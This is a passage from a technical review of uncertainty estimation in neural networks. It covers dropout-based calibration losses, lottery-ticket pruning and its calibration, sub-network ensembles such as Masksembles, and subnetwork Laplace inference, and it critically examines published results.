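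The ECE loss is closer to the aim, since it compares confidence with accuracy. On the two moons dataset, it reduced the average entropy of both correct and incorrect predictions, to 0.084 and 0.455. ECE is also awkward to minimise by gradient descent, because it groups predictions and changes abruptly when one moves between groups. Shamsi and colleagues found that both losses reduced ECE on two artificial datasets, but they did not test them on more realistic data.

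In *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*, Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025) applied the entropy loss to heart scans, photographs of cats and dogs, and measurements of breast tumours. They describe it as a way to make wrong predictions uncertain, but their formula also adds the entropy of every prediction. On its own, the entropy term reduced ECE in four of seven comparisons and increased it in three. For heart scans with ResNet-50 features, ECE rose from 1.97% to 2.81%.

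The results improved when Asgharnezhad and colleagues also searched for the best drop rates and layer sizes. In the same comparison, three search methods reduced the ECE to between 0.80% and 1.16%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from tuning. The researchers did not test any of the models on data from another hospital or scanner.

Their main measure of uncertainty also favours certain predictions. It is the share of predictions that are either correct and certain or incorrect and uncertain. On the heart scans with ResNet-50 features, ordinary MC dropout was right 97.13% of the time but scored 94.25% on this measure. Calling every prediction certain would have raised the score to 97.13% while flagging none of the errors.

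Kugathasan and Khan propose a loss term based on the spread between dropout passes. They run ten passes, compute the variance $u$ of each class's raw score across them, and define certainty as $1-\tanh(u)$. For each class, the term penalises the gap between mean confidence and mean certainty over a batch of images. Their only dropout layer is just before the classifier, which makes training seven times faster than with ten full passes.

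The stated reason for the loss is that a confident prediction should have a small spread, but the loss may work for a different reason. With ten equally common classes, the mean confidence for each class over a batch is about 0.1, however confident the individual predictions are. The loss therefore pulls the mean certainty towards 0.1 too, which requires a variance of about 1.5. This makes the sub-networks disagree more, regardless of whether they disagree on the right images.

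Even so, the loss performed well on altered images. Kugathasan and Khan combined it with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the combined loss gave an ECE of 9.1%, compared with 11.5% and 12.2% for two other losses designed for calibration. They also trained each network on one of four image styles (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested it on the other three. The average ECE was 20.5%, compared with 28.9% for the better of the two alternatives. Accuracy was slightly lower, at 39.2% compared with 40.9%.

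The new term's advantage over temperature scaling is less clear. With ordinary cross-entropy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the new term reduced ECE only from 2.92% to 2.81%, while temperature scaling reduced it to 0.87%. With focal loss, the new term reached 0.59% and temperature scaling 0.64%.

### Training sub-networks to differ by the size of the error

For regression, Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Regression Loss for Non-Parametric Uncertainty Optimization*, identify a more basic problem with dropout training. Let $\tilde f$ be the prediction of a random sub-network for an input with target $y$. The average squared error over masks splits into two parts:

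$$\mathbb E\big[(\tilde f-y)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb E[\tilde f]-y\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\tilde f).$$

Ordinary dropout training minimises both the squared error of the sub-networks' average prediction and the variance of their predictions, so it directly reduces the spread that MC dropout later uses to measure uncertainty. Suppose the target is 8 and two equally likely sub-networks predict 6 and 10. Their average is correct, but their mean squared error is 4, all of it from the variance, so training pulls both predictions towards 8.

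Sicking and colleagues give the full network and its sub-networks different tasks. The full network's prediction $f$ should match the target. Each sub-network should differ from $f$ by as much as $f$ differs from the target:

$$L=(f-y)^2+\beta\big(|\tilde f-f|-|f-y|\big)^2.$$

The second term is the second-moment loss, weighted by $\beta$. If the full network predicts 8 and the target is 10, a sub-network that predicts either 6 or 10 has zero second-moment loss. This term adjusts only the sub-networks' predictions, so it does not pull the full network towards them.

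The loss doesn't determine whether a sub-network predicts above or below the full network. If the full network predicts 8, and half the sub-networks predict 6 and half predict 10, the sub-networks' standard deviation is 2. If they all predict 10, it is zero, although each is still 2 away from the full network. Sicking and colleagues therefore measure uncertainty as the standard deviation plus the distance between the sub-networks' mean and the full network's prediction. In their experiments, the standard deviation made up more than 80% of the total on average.

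Sicking and colleagues tested the second-moment loss on 13 tabular datasets, using a version of ECE adapted to regression. To create shifted data, they split the examples by their main direction of variation or by target value, and tested on a range left out of training, either between the training values or beyond them. On ordinary test data, the method was as well calibrated as an ensemble of five networks that each also predicted a variance. These two methods had the lowest calibration errors under three of the four kinds of shift. The authors found the second-moment loss more stable across datasets, although average results were similar and it overestimated the uncertainty on three datasets.

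Matching a five-network ensemble with a single network is a strong result, and the comparison includes shifted data. But the method depends on the full network's errors during training. An over-parameterised network can fit its training data exactly, and then $|f-y|$ is zero for every example and the second-moment loss trains the sub-networks to agree. Losses meant to reward doubt about wrong answers have the same problem when a classifier gets almost every training example right. Measuring the errors on held-out examples would avoid this, but would leave fewer examples to train the full network.

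## Selecting sub-networks by pruning, singly and in sets

GFlowOut learns which masks to draw more often, but it keeps every weight. Pruning permanently deletes weights or units, usually to make a network smaller and faster. It leaves one sub-network with a fixed mask, which makes the same prediction on every pass. Estimating uncertainty from disagreement between predictions therefore requires several pruned sub-networks, or some randomness in the one that remains. Uncertainty can also help decide what to prune, but few methods use it for this. Most keep the largest weights or the units that most reduce the loss.

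### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Researchers had long been able to delete over 90% of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy, but small networks with the same surviving connections were hard to train from scratch. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, traced the difficulty to the starting weights. They hypothesised that a large, randomly initialised network contains a small sub-network that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone from its original starting weights. They call such a sub-network a winning ticket because its connections received good starting values by chance.

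Suppose the full network starts from weights $\theta_0$ and reaches its lowest validation loss after $j$ training steps, with test accuracy $a$. A mask $m$ gives a winning ticket if the sub-network $m\odot\theta_0$, trained on the same data, needs $j'$ steps and reaches accuracy $a'$ with

$$j'\le j,\qquad a'\ge a,\qquad \|m\|_0\ll|\theta|.$$

Here $\|m\|_0$ is the number of ones in the mask and $|\theta|$ is the number of weights in the full network. The standard way to find such a mask is iterative magnitude pruning:

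1. Save the random starting weights.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete a fixed share of the remaining weights, often 20%, choosing those closest to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network is small enough, then train it one last time.

If each round prunes 20% of the remaining weights, about 21% are left after seven rounds and about 3.5% after 15. Each round requires a complete training run, so the search takes far more compute than training the full network once. One-shot pruning removes all the unwanted weights after a single run. Frankle and Carbin also found winning tickets this way, but they found smaller ones with iterative pruning.

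The first test used a fully connected network with 266,000 weights on handwritten digits. With 21% of the weights left, the pruned network reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network. Accuracy peaked with 13.5% left, at more than 0.3 percentage points above the full network's. With 3.6% left, fewer than 10,000 weights, the pruned network performed about as well as the full network.

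A control experiment kept the masks but drew new random starting weights. The sub-network with 21% of the weights then took 2.5 times as long to reach its lowest validation loss and was half a point less accurate than with its original starting weights, so the mask alone does not explain the ticket's success. On CIFAR-10, pruning improved the accuracy of three small convolutional networks by up to 3.5 points. Early in pruning, two of these networks kept or even improved their accuracy with new starting weights, which suggests that the pattern of connections itself helps somewhat. Deeper networks trained at high learning rates gave winning tickets only if the rate started low and rose gradually.

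Frankle and Carbin also combined pruning with dropout. A drop rate of 0.5 improved the accuracy of the three convolutional networks by 2.1 to 3.0 points, and pruning then added up to 2.3, 4.6 and 4.7 points. The two seem to complement each other, at least for accuracy on familiar data. The definition of a winning ticket does not include confidence, so a ticket can match the full network's accuracy and be worse calibrated.

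### How many good sub-networks one network holds

A set of sub-networks is useful for measuring uncertainty only if several of them predict well and differ from each other. Diaz-Ortiz, Kempinski and colleagues (2023), in *Using Cooperative Game Theory to Prune Neural Networks*, give some direct evidence that such sub-networks exist. They pruned the image classifier AlexNet by weight size and, separately, by a measure of each neuron's contribution to accuracy. The two rankings agreed only loosely, so the methods kept quite different sub-networks, but these had similar accuracy.

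Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, randomly shuffled the masks of winning tickets within each layer, keeping the number of weights per layer the same. In ResNet-18 and VGG-11, the shuffled masks trained to an accuracy close to the tickets'. A small vision transformer lost much more accuracy. For convolutional networks, many masks may therefore be nearly as good as the winning one, provided each layer keeps the right number of weights. But the researchers knew those numbers only because they had already run the iterative search.

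In *A Combinatorial Theory of Dropout*, Dhayalkar (2025) makes the much stronger claim that the number of good sub-networks grows exponentially with network width. The theory treats each mask as a point and links two masks if they differ in one entry. With three entries, the masks are the corners of a cube. A sub-network counts as good if its test loss minus its training loss is below 0.02. According to the theory, the good sub-networks lie close together, so changing one entry of a good mask usually gives another good one.

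To test the claim about width, Dhayalkar trained fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers, each 4 to 512 units wide, on handwritten digits. Dhayalkar then applied 200 random masks to each network that kept each weight with probability 0.8. The share of good sub-networks rose quickly with width and reached 100% at moderate widths.

The main problem is the definition of a good sub-network. A sub-network that gives every digit a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30 on both training and test data, so its score is zero and it counts as good. This can matter in practice, since in another of the paper's tests the dropout sub-networks of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had an average test loss of 3.11, worse than giving all ten classes equal probability.

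The masks in the experiment are also not typical of all possible masks. If a network has 1,000 weights, nearly all possible masks keep between 450 and 550 of them, but masks that keep each weight with a probability of 0.8 keep about 800. A sample of such masks can't be used to estimate what share of all masks is good. The proof treats the sampled masks as uniform and assumes that most of them generalise well, which is close to assuming the conclusion. If the share of good masks stays constant, their number grows exponentially anyway, because each extra weight doubles the number of possible masks.

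The results seem to support a more modest claim, that removing a random fifth of the weights from a wide network trained on an easy task rarely creates a gap between training and test loss. Dhayalkar tested the effect of width only on handwritten digits, but also tested some of the other claims on CIFAR-10.

Even many good sub-networks may not give useful uncertainty estimates. Dhayalkar averaged the predictions of 100 sub-networks and compared the entropy for correct and incorrect answers. It was 1.091 for correct answers and 1.099 for incorrect ones with the fully connected network on digits, and 1.328 and 1.342 with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Entropy was higher for incorrect answers, as it should be, but the difference is much too small to flag individual errors.

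### Retraining a winning ticket on other data

A mask found on source data might keep only the connections that suit that data. Desai, Zhan and Aly (2019), in *Evaluating Lottery Tickets Under Distributional Shifts*, tested this with Amazon reviews of books, electronics, films, CDs and household goods. A convolutional network classified each review as positive or negative, with 20,000 training reviews per category. They pruned 35% of the remaining weights in each of 20 rounds, leaving about 0.02% of the original weights.

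Desai and colleagues then took the mask from one category and retrained the sub-network on another, starting from either the original weights or new random ones. They compared the results with those of a ticket found in the target category itself. Masks from books and electronics lost 3–5% in accuracy on other categories, with up to 90% of the weights removed. Masks from CDs did better than the target categories' own tickets, even with more than 99% of the weights removed. They have no explanation for this and allow that it may be a coincidence, especially since the full network performed worst on CDs.

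The starting weights hardly mattered until about 96% of the weights were pruned. Beyond that, sub-networks with new random weights became unstable, while those with the original weights declined more slowly. Whether resetting is necessary therefore seems to depend on how much one prunes, which helps to reconcile conflicting reports.

Desai and colleagues tested whether a mask can be reused, not whether a trained model works on unfamiliar data. They retrained every transferred sub-network with 20,000 labelled reviews from the target category. A hospital that has bought a classifier but has no labelled scans of its own could not do this. Desai and colleagues also measured only accuracy.

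In *Calibrate and Prune*, Venkatesh, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2020) asked whether a better-calibrated network contains better lottery tickets. They suspected that the largest weights, which magnitude pruning keeps, are the most useful but also the most likely to cause overconfidence. If the training loss discourages overconfidence, those weights should change, and magnitude pruning should then select a different sub-network.

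One of their losses uses the variance between several dropout passes. For a training example with variance $\alpha_i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it is

$$(1-\alpha_i)\,\text{cross-entropy}_i+\alpha_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,p_i\big),$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted distribution over classes and $U$ gives every class the same probability. When the passes agree, the loss is close to ordinary cross-entropy. When they disagree, it pulls the prediction towards equal probabilities. A second loss adds $\lambda\beta_i\,\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_i)$ to the cross-entropy. The weight $\beta_i$ is 1 for a wrong answer and one minus the confidence for a correct one, so a correct answer at confidence 0.99 has a weight of only 0.01. Like the earlier losses that reward doubt about wrong answers, it has little effect once the network fits its training data.

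Uncertainty therefore affects the choice of sub-network only indirectly. The dropout variance changes the weights during training, and pruning then ranks them by size as usual.

The calibration losses made little difference on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. They improved the tickets' accuracy by 0.3 to 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. When Venkatesh and colleagues found tickets on one half of CIFAR-10 and retrained them on the other half, the gain was about one point. The two halves of the dataset differ mainly by chance, although Venkatesh and colleagues describe this as a moderate shift.

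The effect was larger on corrupted images. They took tickets found on clean CIFAR-10 images, retrained them on 9,000 images with one corruption at its strongest level, and tested them on another 1,000. With fog, frost or snow, tickets from the calibrated networks were as much as 10 to 12 points more accurate than ordinary ones. The sampling error with 1,000 test images is about 1.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Of the 12 corruptions, only reduced contrast went against the pattern.

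Venkatesh and colleagues report that ECE, NLL and the Brier score improved too, but they give these results only as graphs. Higher accuracy alone would improve NLL and the Brier score. They did not compare the tickets with ordinary ones after temperature scaling. Because they retrained on the corrupted images, the experiment cannot show how well calibrated a ticket stays on a corruption absent from its training data.

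### Calibration after pruning

In *Quantifying lottery tickets under label noise*, Arora, Irto and colleagues measured calibration but did not try to improve it. They shuffled 20% of the training labels, trained networks of very different sizes, and pruned each with iterative magnitude pruning. On CIFAR-10, pruning reduced the largest ResNet-18 from 23.7 million weights to 57,000 and its test error from 13.7% to 12.9%. It reduced a version with 1.7 million weights to 20,000 and its error from 18.7% to 13.0%. The pruned networks' errors are slightly too low because the researchers chose the level of pruning with the lowest test error.

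Pruning also changed the networks from overconfident to underconfident. The pruned networks had a higher ECE than the full networks when measured against the true labels (0.122 vs. 0.101 on CIFAR-10 and 0.114 vs. 0.052 on handwritten digits). But when the test labels had the same noise as the training labels, the best pruned networks were close to optimally calibrated.

The label noise probably explains this. When a fifth of the labels are shuffled among ten equally common classes, about a tenth of the shuffled labels are still right by chance, so 82% of all labels are correct. A network that had learned the distribution of the noisy labels perfectly would be about 82% confident even on images it could classify with certainty. That confidence is correct for the noisy data but too low for clean data. The result is a small case of distribution shift in the labels, and it suggests that pruning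 can preserve the faults of the training data.

Arora and colleagues also used artificial data with two classes, for which they could compute the true probabilities. The pruned networks predicted probabilities close to the true ones, while the full networks were overconfident. But small networks that had never been pruned were about as well calibrated as the pruned ones. The benefit may therefore come from having fewer weights, regardless of which ones pruning keeps.

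Bayesian networks offer a more direct way to use uncertainty in pruning. In the networks that Kuhn and colleagues trained, every weight has a normal distribution with a learned mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prediction averages ten draws of the weights. (A cheaper approach gives only some of the weights a distribution.) The researchers compared three scores, in each case deleting the weights with the lowest values:

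$$\frac{|\mu|}{\sigma},\qquad \sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2},\qquad |\mu|.$$

If weight A has $\mu=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.01$, and weight B has $\mu=0.2$ and $\sigma=0.2$, the first score is 10 for A and 1 for B. Pruning by this score therefore removes B, whose value is uncertain. The other two scores are higher for B, so pruning by either one removes A.

On CIFAR-10, the pruned Bayesian networks nearly always matched their full versions up to a sparsity of about 90%. For VGG-11, the choice among the three scores made almost no difference to accuracy. In the vision transformer, the second score did badly, while pruning with the other two improved accuracy until half of the weights were gone. Kuhn and colleagues recommend relying mainly on the mean and secondarily on the standard deviation.

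They measured calibration with a version of ECE that counts every confidence group equally. The calibration error barely depended on the pruning score, except where the second score had also ruined accuracy, so using weight uncertainty to choose what to prune brought no visible gain in calibration. The error fell at very high sparsities in ResNet-18 and the transformer, but accuracy fell as well, so this is a poor argument for heavy pruning.

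Their most practical result is a way to reduce training time. One round of training for VGG-11 took 72 minutes with the Bayesian method and 13 minutes without it. They therefore found tickets in ordinary networks, copied the weights into the means of a Bayesian network, and used Bayesian training only for the last round. At that rate, 20 Bayesian rounds would take 24 hours, while 20 ordinary rounds plus one Bayesian round would take about five and a half. The transplanted tickets were about as accurate as fully Bayesian ones for ResNet-18 and VGG-11, though not for the transformer, and they kept the Bayesian networks' better calibration. These tests all used ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so it is an open question whether the better calibration holds on shifted data.

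### Dropout variance as a guide to ticket size

Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues use uncertainty from dropout to decide how large a winning ticket should be. A full trained network is so redundant that removing a few neurons hardly changes its output. In a minimal network every neuron matters, so removing some of them should change the output a great deal. They look for the size at which this happens:

1. Choose a rate $r$ and remove exactly that share of the neurons at random.
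2. Drop each remaining neuron with probability $r$.
3. Run what is left on a randomly chosen input and record the output.
4. Repeat many times and compute the variance of the outputs.
5. Find the rate $r^*$ with the highest variance and take $d=1-r^*$ as the size of the ticket.

For a fully connected network on handwritten digits, the variance peaked at a rate of 0.825, which suggests a ticket with 17.5% of the neurons. For the convolutional network LeNet5, it peaked at 0.775, which suggests 22.5%. Every run uses a new input as well as new masks, so this variance includes ordinary differences between inputs, unlike the variance that MC dropout computes for a single input.

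The estimated size then enters the choice of neurons. If $\nu(C)$ is the accuracy of the network with only the neurons in the set $C$, the importance of neuron $i$ is

$$\beta_d(i)=\mathbb E\big[\nu(C\cup\{i\})-\nu(C)\big],$$

where each of the other neurons is in $C$ with probability $d$. This is the average gain in accuracy from adding neuron $i$ to a random team of about the right size. With $d=0.5$ it is the Banzhaf index, which political scientists use to measure the power of a voter. The method keeps the neurons with the highest values and does not retrain the network.

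Setting $d$ from the dropout variance, an uncertainty estimate, gave better results than using 0.5 when Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues ranked the neurons of LeNet5 only once, but clearly worse results when they pruned step by step and ranked the remaining neurons again each time. Step-by-step pruning was much the better procedure overall, with 87.1% accuracy at the estimated ticket size compared with 58.5% for a single ranking. Building the sub-network up from nothing reached 91.6%.

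The method did better than magnitude pruning on the small networks but slightly worse on AlexNet, where the large number of neurons made their importance hard to estimate. Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues did not measure calibration or test on shifted data. Using dropout variance to choose a sub-network does not necessarily make its predictions better calibrated, because the importance score rewards only accuracy.

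### Neurons as slot machines

A multi-armed bandit problem is that of a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. Each play reveals a little about one machine, and the gambler has to divide a limited number of plays between promising machines and ones that are still little known. Ameen and Vadera (2026), in *Structured Neuron Pruning in Deep Neural Networks Using Multi-Armed Bandits*, treat each neuron in a layer as a machine. To play it, they switch the neuron off temporarily and compare the loss on a small batch of data with and without it. If $\Delta$ is the reduction in loss from switching the neuron off, the reward is

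$$r=\min\left\{1,\max\left\{0,\frac{\tau+\Delta}{c}\right\}\right\}.$$

The tolerance $\tau$ allows a small increase in loss, and $c$ sets the scale. A high reward means the neuron is safe to remove. For example, with $\tau=0.02$ and $c=0.04$, the reward is 0.5 if removing the neuron leaves the loss unchanged, and 0 if removing it raises the loss by 0.02 or more.

The most successful rule for choosing the next neuron was UCB1, which picks the neuron with the highest value of

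$$\mu_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{n_i}},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the neuron's average reward so far, $n_i$ is the number of times it has been tested, and $t$ is the current round. The second term is a bonus for neurons with few tests. Suppose that in round 100 one neuron has an average reward of 0.6 after ten tests and another has 0.5 after three. Their values are 1.56 and 2.25, so UCB1 tests the second one next. When the budget of tests runs out, the algorithm deletes the neurons with the highest average rewards.

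Ameen and Vadera set the budget to at least twice the number of neurons. At that minimum, UCB1 has little room to adapt. With 512 neurons, its bonus for a neuron tested once exceeds its bonus for one tested twice by more than 1, the largest possible difference in reward. UCB1 would therefore test every neuron exactly twice, as a fixed schedule would. This may be why all eight bandit rules reached the same 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the layer had 512 neurons.

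The bandits did well against simpler pruning methods. When Ameen and Vadera used them to remove 62% of the neurons in one layer of a LeNet trained on handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 98% to 99%. Removing the same share by weight size lowered it to 97%. When they removed half of the 4,096 neurons in one layer of AlexNet, UCB1 raised accuracy on ImageNet from 56% to 58%, while pruning by weight size lowered it to 53%. Over 14 such tests, UCB1 had the best average rank. Measuring how a removal changes the loss is evidently better than guessing the effect from the size of the weights.

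UCB1 selects neurons using uncertainty about their reward, not uncertainty in the network's prediction for a particular image. This uncertainty only guides the search, while the loss on the source data determines whether a neuron is pruned. Ameen and Vadera tested neither calibration nor shifted data, so the method is relevant here as an efficient way to prune, which could be combined with a different kind of reward.

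### Sets with a controlled overlap

An ensemble of sub-networks needs fewer resources if they share weights, but the more they share, the more alike their predictions tend to be. In *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues let the developer choose how much the sub-networks share. MC dropout keeps drawing new random masks, which they replace with a small fixed set drawn before training. For each training example, the network uses one of these masks at random. To make a prediction, it runs once with each mask and averages the results.

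They attribute MC dropout's weakness to its constantly changing masks. They think that because every unit has to work with every combination of other units, all the sub-networks are pushed towards the same predictions. Using four fixed masks instead trains the same four sub-networks throughout.

Three numbers define the masks: how many there are ($N$), how many ones each contains ($M$), and a scale $S$. The algorithm starts with $N$ rows of $M\times S$ zeros, sets $M$ random entries in each row to one, and discards any position that no mask uses. Two masks have on average $M/S$ ones in common. Together they cover $2M-M/S$ positions, so the shared fraction is about

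$$\frac{M/S}{2M-M/S}=\frac{1}{2S-1}.$$

With $M=100$ and $S=2$, two masks share 50 of 150 positions, or a third. With $S=1$, all the masks are identical, which gives an ordinary single network. As $S$ grows, the overlap goes to zero and the set approaches a deep ensemble. With a very large number of masks, the method becomes MC dropout.

Durasov and colleagues used four masks, and gave the methods they compared four passes or four networks. On CIFAR-10 they let the network grow. On ImageNet they kept its size fixed, so less overlap meant smaller sub-networks.

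| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Size | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Single network | 89% | 0.06 | 1× | 10 min |
| CIFAR-10 | MC dropout | 90% | 0.01 | 1× | 12 min |
| CIFAR-10 | Masksembles | 92% | 0.01 | 2.3× | 16 min |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble | 92% | 0.01 | 4× | 40 min |
| ImageNet | Single network | 71% | 0.07 | 1× | 50 h |
| ImageNet | MC dropout | 69% | 0.03 | 1× | 80 h |
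| ImageNet | Masksembles, overlap 0.7 | 72% | 0.03 | 1× | 55 h |
| ImageNet | Masksembles, overlap 0.2 | 70% | 0.02 | 1× | 70 h |
| ImageNet | Deep ensemble | 74% | 0.02 | 4× | 200 h |

On CIFAR-10, Masksembles matched the ensemble with little more than half its weights and less than half its training time. On ImageNet, it matched the ensemble's ECE, but its accuracy was two to four points lower. Durasov and colleagues call this accuracy very close to the ensemble's, which seems generous. Reducing the overlap from 0.7 to 0.2 improved ECE from 0.03 to 0.02 but lowered accuracy by two points. An overlap of 0.2 corresponds to $S=3$, so each sub-network has a third of the channels in the masked layers.

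They also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on images with 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Masksembles was about as accurate and well calibrated as the ensemble, and consistently better than MC dropout with a tuned drop rate. This is stronger evidence about shifted data than the single-ticket tests provide, because the networks had not been trained on the corruptions. However, uncertainty plays no part in selecting the sub-networks. The masks are random, and nobody checks whether one set produces more useful disagreement between predictions than another.

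### Separate training for each sub-network

*Ex uno plures* (2021) removes the overlap by pruning one network into sub-networks that share no weights, then training each independently. With four equal shares, each sub-network has at most a quarter of the original weights, and all four together take up no more space than the original. Training them separately should also give them some of the diversity that makes deep ensembles work. On several image datasets, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the sub-networks together rivalled a deep ensemble in accuracy and uncertainty, while using a similar amount of computation to MC dropout. The drawback is reduced capacity, since each sub-network must do the whole task with a fraction of the weights. The method also doesn't use disagreement between sub-networks when assigning weights to them.

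Members can also differ because their training emphasises different examples. *Distributionally Robust Ensemble of Lottery Tickets Towards Calibrated Sparse Network Training* (2023) trains several sparse tickets on differently weighted versions of the same data. Distributionally robust training chooses the example weights that make the loss largest, within a limit on how far the weights can move from equal. A limit of zero gives ordinary training, and widening it puts more weight on hard examples. The method gives each ticket a different limit, so some tickets specialise in easy examples and others in harder ones.

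Averaging such tickets should reduce confidence in wrong answers. Suppose three tickets give a wrong answer probabilities of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.50. Their average is 0.72, while an ensemble of three tickets like the first would still give it 0.95. The paper reports better calibration without a loss of accuracy, and includes tests on out-of-distribution data. Its "uncertainty set" is the set of allowed weightings, and represents uncertainty about the distribution of the data. The method doesn't select tickets by measuring how much they disagree.

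Dropsembles, from *Uncertainty modeling for fine-tuned implicit functions* (2024), is the method closest to the situation of a hospital with a few labelled scans of its own. It trains a single network with dropout on a large source dataset, then draws a handful of masks and fixes them. Each mask gives a sub-network, which continues training separately on the smaller, shifted target dataset. The sub-networks start with many weights in common but end up with their own values, so they have to be stored separately.

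Dropsembles saves time by doing the source training only once. If that training takes ten hours and fine-tuning each network takes one, an ensemble of four networks needs 44 hours and Dropsembles needs 14. The main application was reconstructing the shape of the lumbar spine. The network learned from clean, synthetic anatomical data and then had to work from low-resolution magnetic resonance scans. Dropsembles reached about the same accuracy and calibration as a deep ensemble. The masks are again random, so uncertainty is measured only after fine-tuning. The method also needs labelled target data, which many users of a trained model don't have.

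## Limiting the randomness to a chosen part of the weights

Pruning sets weights to zero. Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference*, keep every weight and instead set the uncertainty of most of them to zero. Their "subnetwork" is the small subset of weights that stays uncertain, and the others keep their trained values. The method has four steps:

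1. Train the network in the usual way, or take one that is already trained.
2. Choose a small subset of the weights.
3. Fit a normal distribution to that subset, including the correlations between weights.
4. Predict with a linearised version of the whole network, which converts uncertainty about the weights into uncertainty about the output.

### The Laplace approximation

Training with weight decay looks for the weights $\hat w$ with the highest posterior probability. Near this peak, the logarithm of the posterior falls off roughly like a parabola. The logarithm of a normal density is exactly a parabola, so the Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. For a single weight, the variance is $1/h$, where $h$ is the curvature of the parabola. A curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 4 gives 0.5.

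With many weights, the curvature is a matrix $H$ and the covariance matrix is $H^{-1}$. Daxberger and colleagues compute it as

$$H=\sum_n J_n^\top A_n J_n+\lambda I.$$

$J_n$ lists how fast each output for training example $n$ changes with each weight, $A_n$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs, and $\lambda$ is the precision of the prior (one divided by its variance). This form, the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, leaves out part of the exact curvature. Faller and Martin (2025), in *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation*, explain that training usually ends at a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some directions, so the exact matrix would give the normal distribution negative variances, which are impossible.

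A covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of weights. The ResNet-18 that Daxberger and colleagues tested has 11,168,000 weights, so at four bytes per entry its matrix would take up about 500 terabytes. The largest subset they could handle was 42,438 weights, 0.38% of the total, which needs 7.2 gigabytes. Inversion time falls even faster than memory use, because it is proportional to the cube of the number of weights. In very large models, any feasible subset is a tiny share of the weights, and researchers often apply the Laplace approximation to small added adapters instead.

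Diagonal Laplace, the usual shortcut, covers all the weights but leaves out their correlations. Suppose an output changes by 2 per unit of one weight and by 1 per unit of another, and the weights have variances of 0.04 and 0.09 and a covariance of −0.03. The output's variance is $4\times0.04+0.09-4\times0.03=0.13$. Without the covariance it would be 0.25, almost twice as large.

### Choosing the uncertain weights

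Ideally, the chosen subset would keep the predictions as close as possible to those from the full posterior. Since this is too hard to compute, Daxberger and colleagues compare the distributions over weights instead. The KL divergence fails here for much the same reason as in the derivation of MC dropout, because the fixed weights have no spread. They use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the weights are independent, its square is

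$$\sum_d \sigma_d^2\,(1-m_d),$$

where $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of weight $d$, and $m_d$ is 1 for a chosen weight and 0 for a fixed one. The sum is the total variance of the fixed weights, so the best subset contains the weights with the highest variances. Independence is a crude assumption, but it affects only the choice of weights, and the normal distribution fitted afterwards includes their correlations.

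Estimating the variances with diagonal Laplace worked poorly because it picked weights attached to "dead" units, whose output was zero for every training image. The training images don't constrain these weights, so they keep the large variance of the prior, but they have almost no effect on predictions. Daxberger and colleagues therefore took the variances from SWAG, which continues training at a high learning rate and fits a normal distribution to the weights it passes through. Weights with no gradient don't move, so SWAG gives them a low variance.

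### Predicting with the linearised network

The last step replaces the network by a straight-line approximation around the trained weights:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x,w)=f(x,\hat w)+J(x)(w-\hat w).$$

If the weights have a normal distribution, so does this output. Its mean is the ordinary prediction and its variance is $s^2=J_S(x)\,H_S^{-1}J_S(x)^\top$, where $S$ marks the chosen weights. This requires no sampling, but it takes one backward pass per output, which is slow with many classes.

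For a classifier with two classes and a single score $f$, the probability is approximately

$$\text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{f}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

A score of 3 gives a probability of 0.95 if the variance is zero and 0.79 if the variance is 10. The formula works like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each input. The temperature is never below 1, so the method can lower confidence but not raise it. With two classes, the predicted class stays the same.

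With more than two classes, the predicted class can differ from the plain network's, although Daxberger and colleagues say it stays the same. This is because each class's score shrinks according to its own variance. If scores of 3 and 2.5 have variances of 10 and 1, they shrink to 1.35 and 2.12, so the prediction changes from the first class to the second. This probably explains why their method's error on CIFAR-10 is about one percentage point higher than the plain network's on both clean and corrupted images.

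### Rotated digits and corrupted photographs

In a small regression test with a gap between two clusters of training points, Daxberger and colleagues treated 50%, 3% or 1% of 2,600 weights as uncertain. The predictions were more uncertain in the gap than those of diagonal Laplace, which treated every weight as uncertain. In tests by Djupskås and colleagues, MC dropout failed in such gaps.

The larger tests used a ResNet-18 with 42,438 uncertain weights. The ensemble had five networks, and MC dropout used 16 passes at a drop rate of 0.1. The first table gives results on handwritten digits rotated by increasing angles.

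| Method | NLL, 0° | NLL, 30° | NLL, 45° | NLL, 90° | ECE, 0° | ECE, 45° | Error, 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.01 | 0.39 | 1.75 | 7.18 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 35% |
| MC dropout | 0.01 | 0.32 | 1.44 | 6.18 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 33% |
| Diagonal Laplace | 0.04 | 0.44 | 1.68 | 7.32 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 35% |
| SWAG | 0.01 | 0.30 | 1.35 | 5.63 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 29% |
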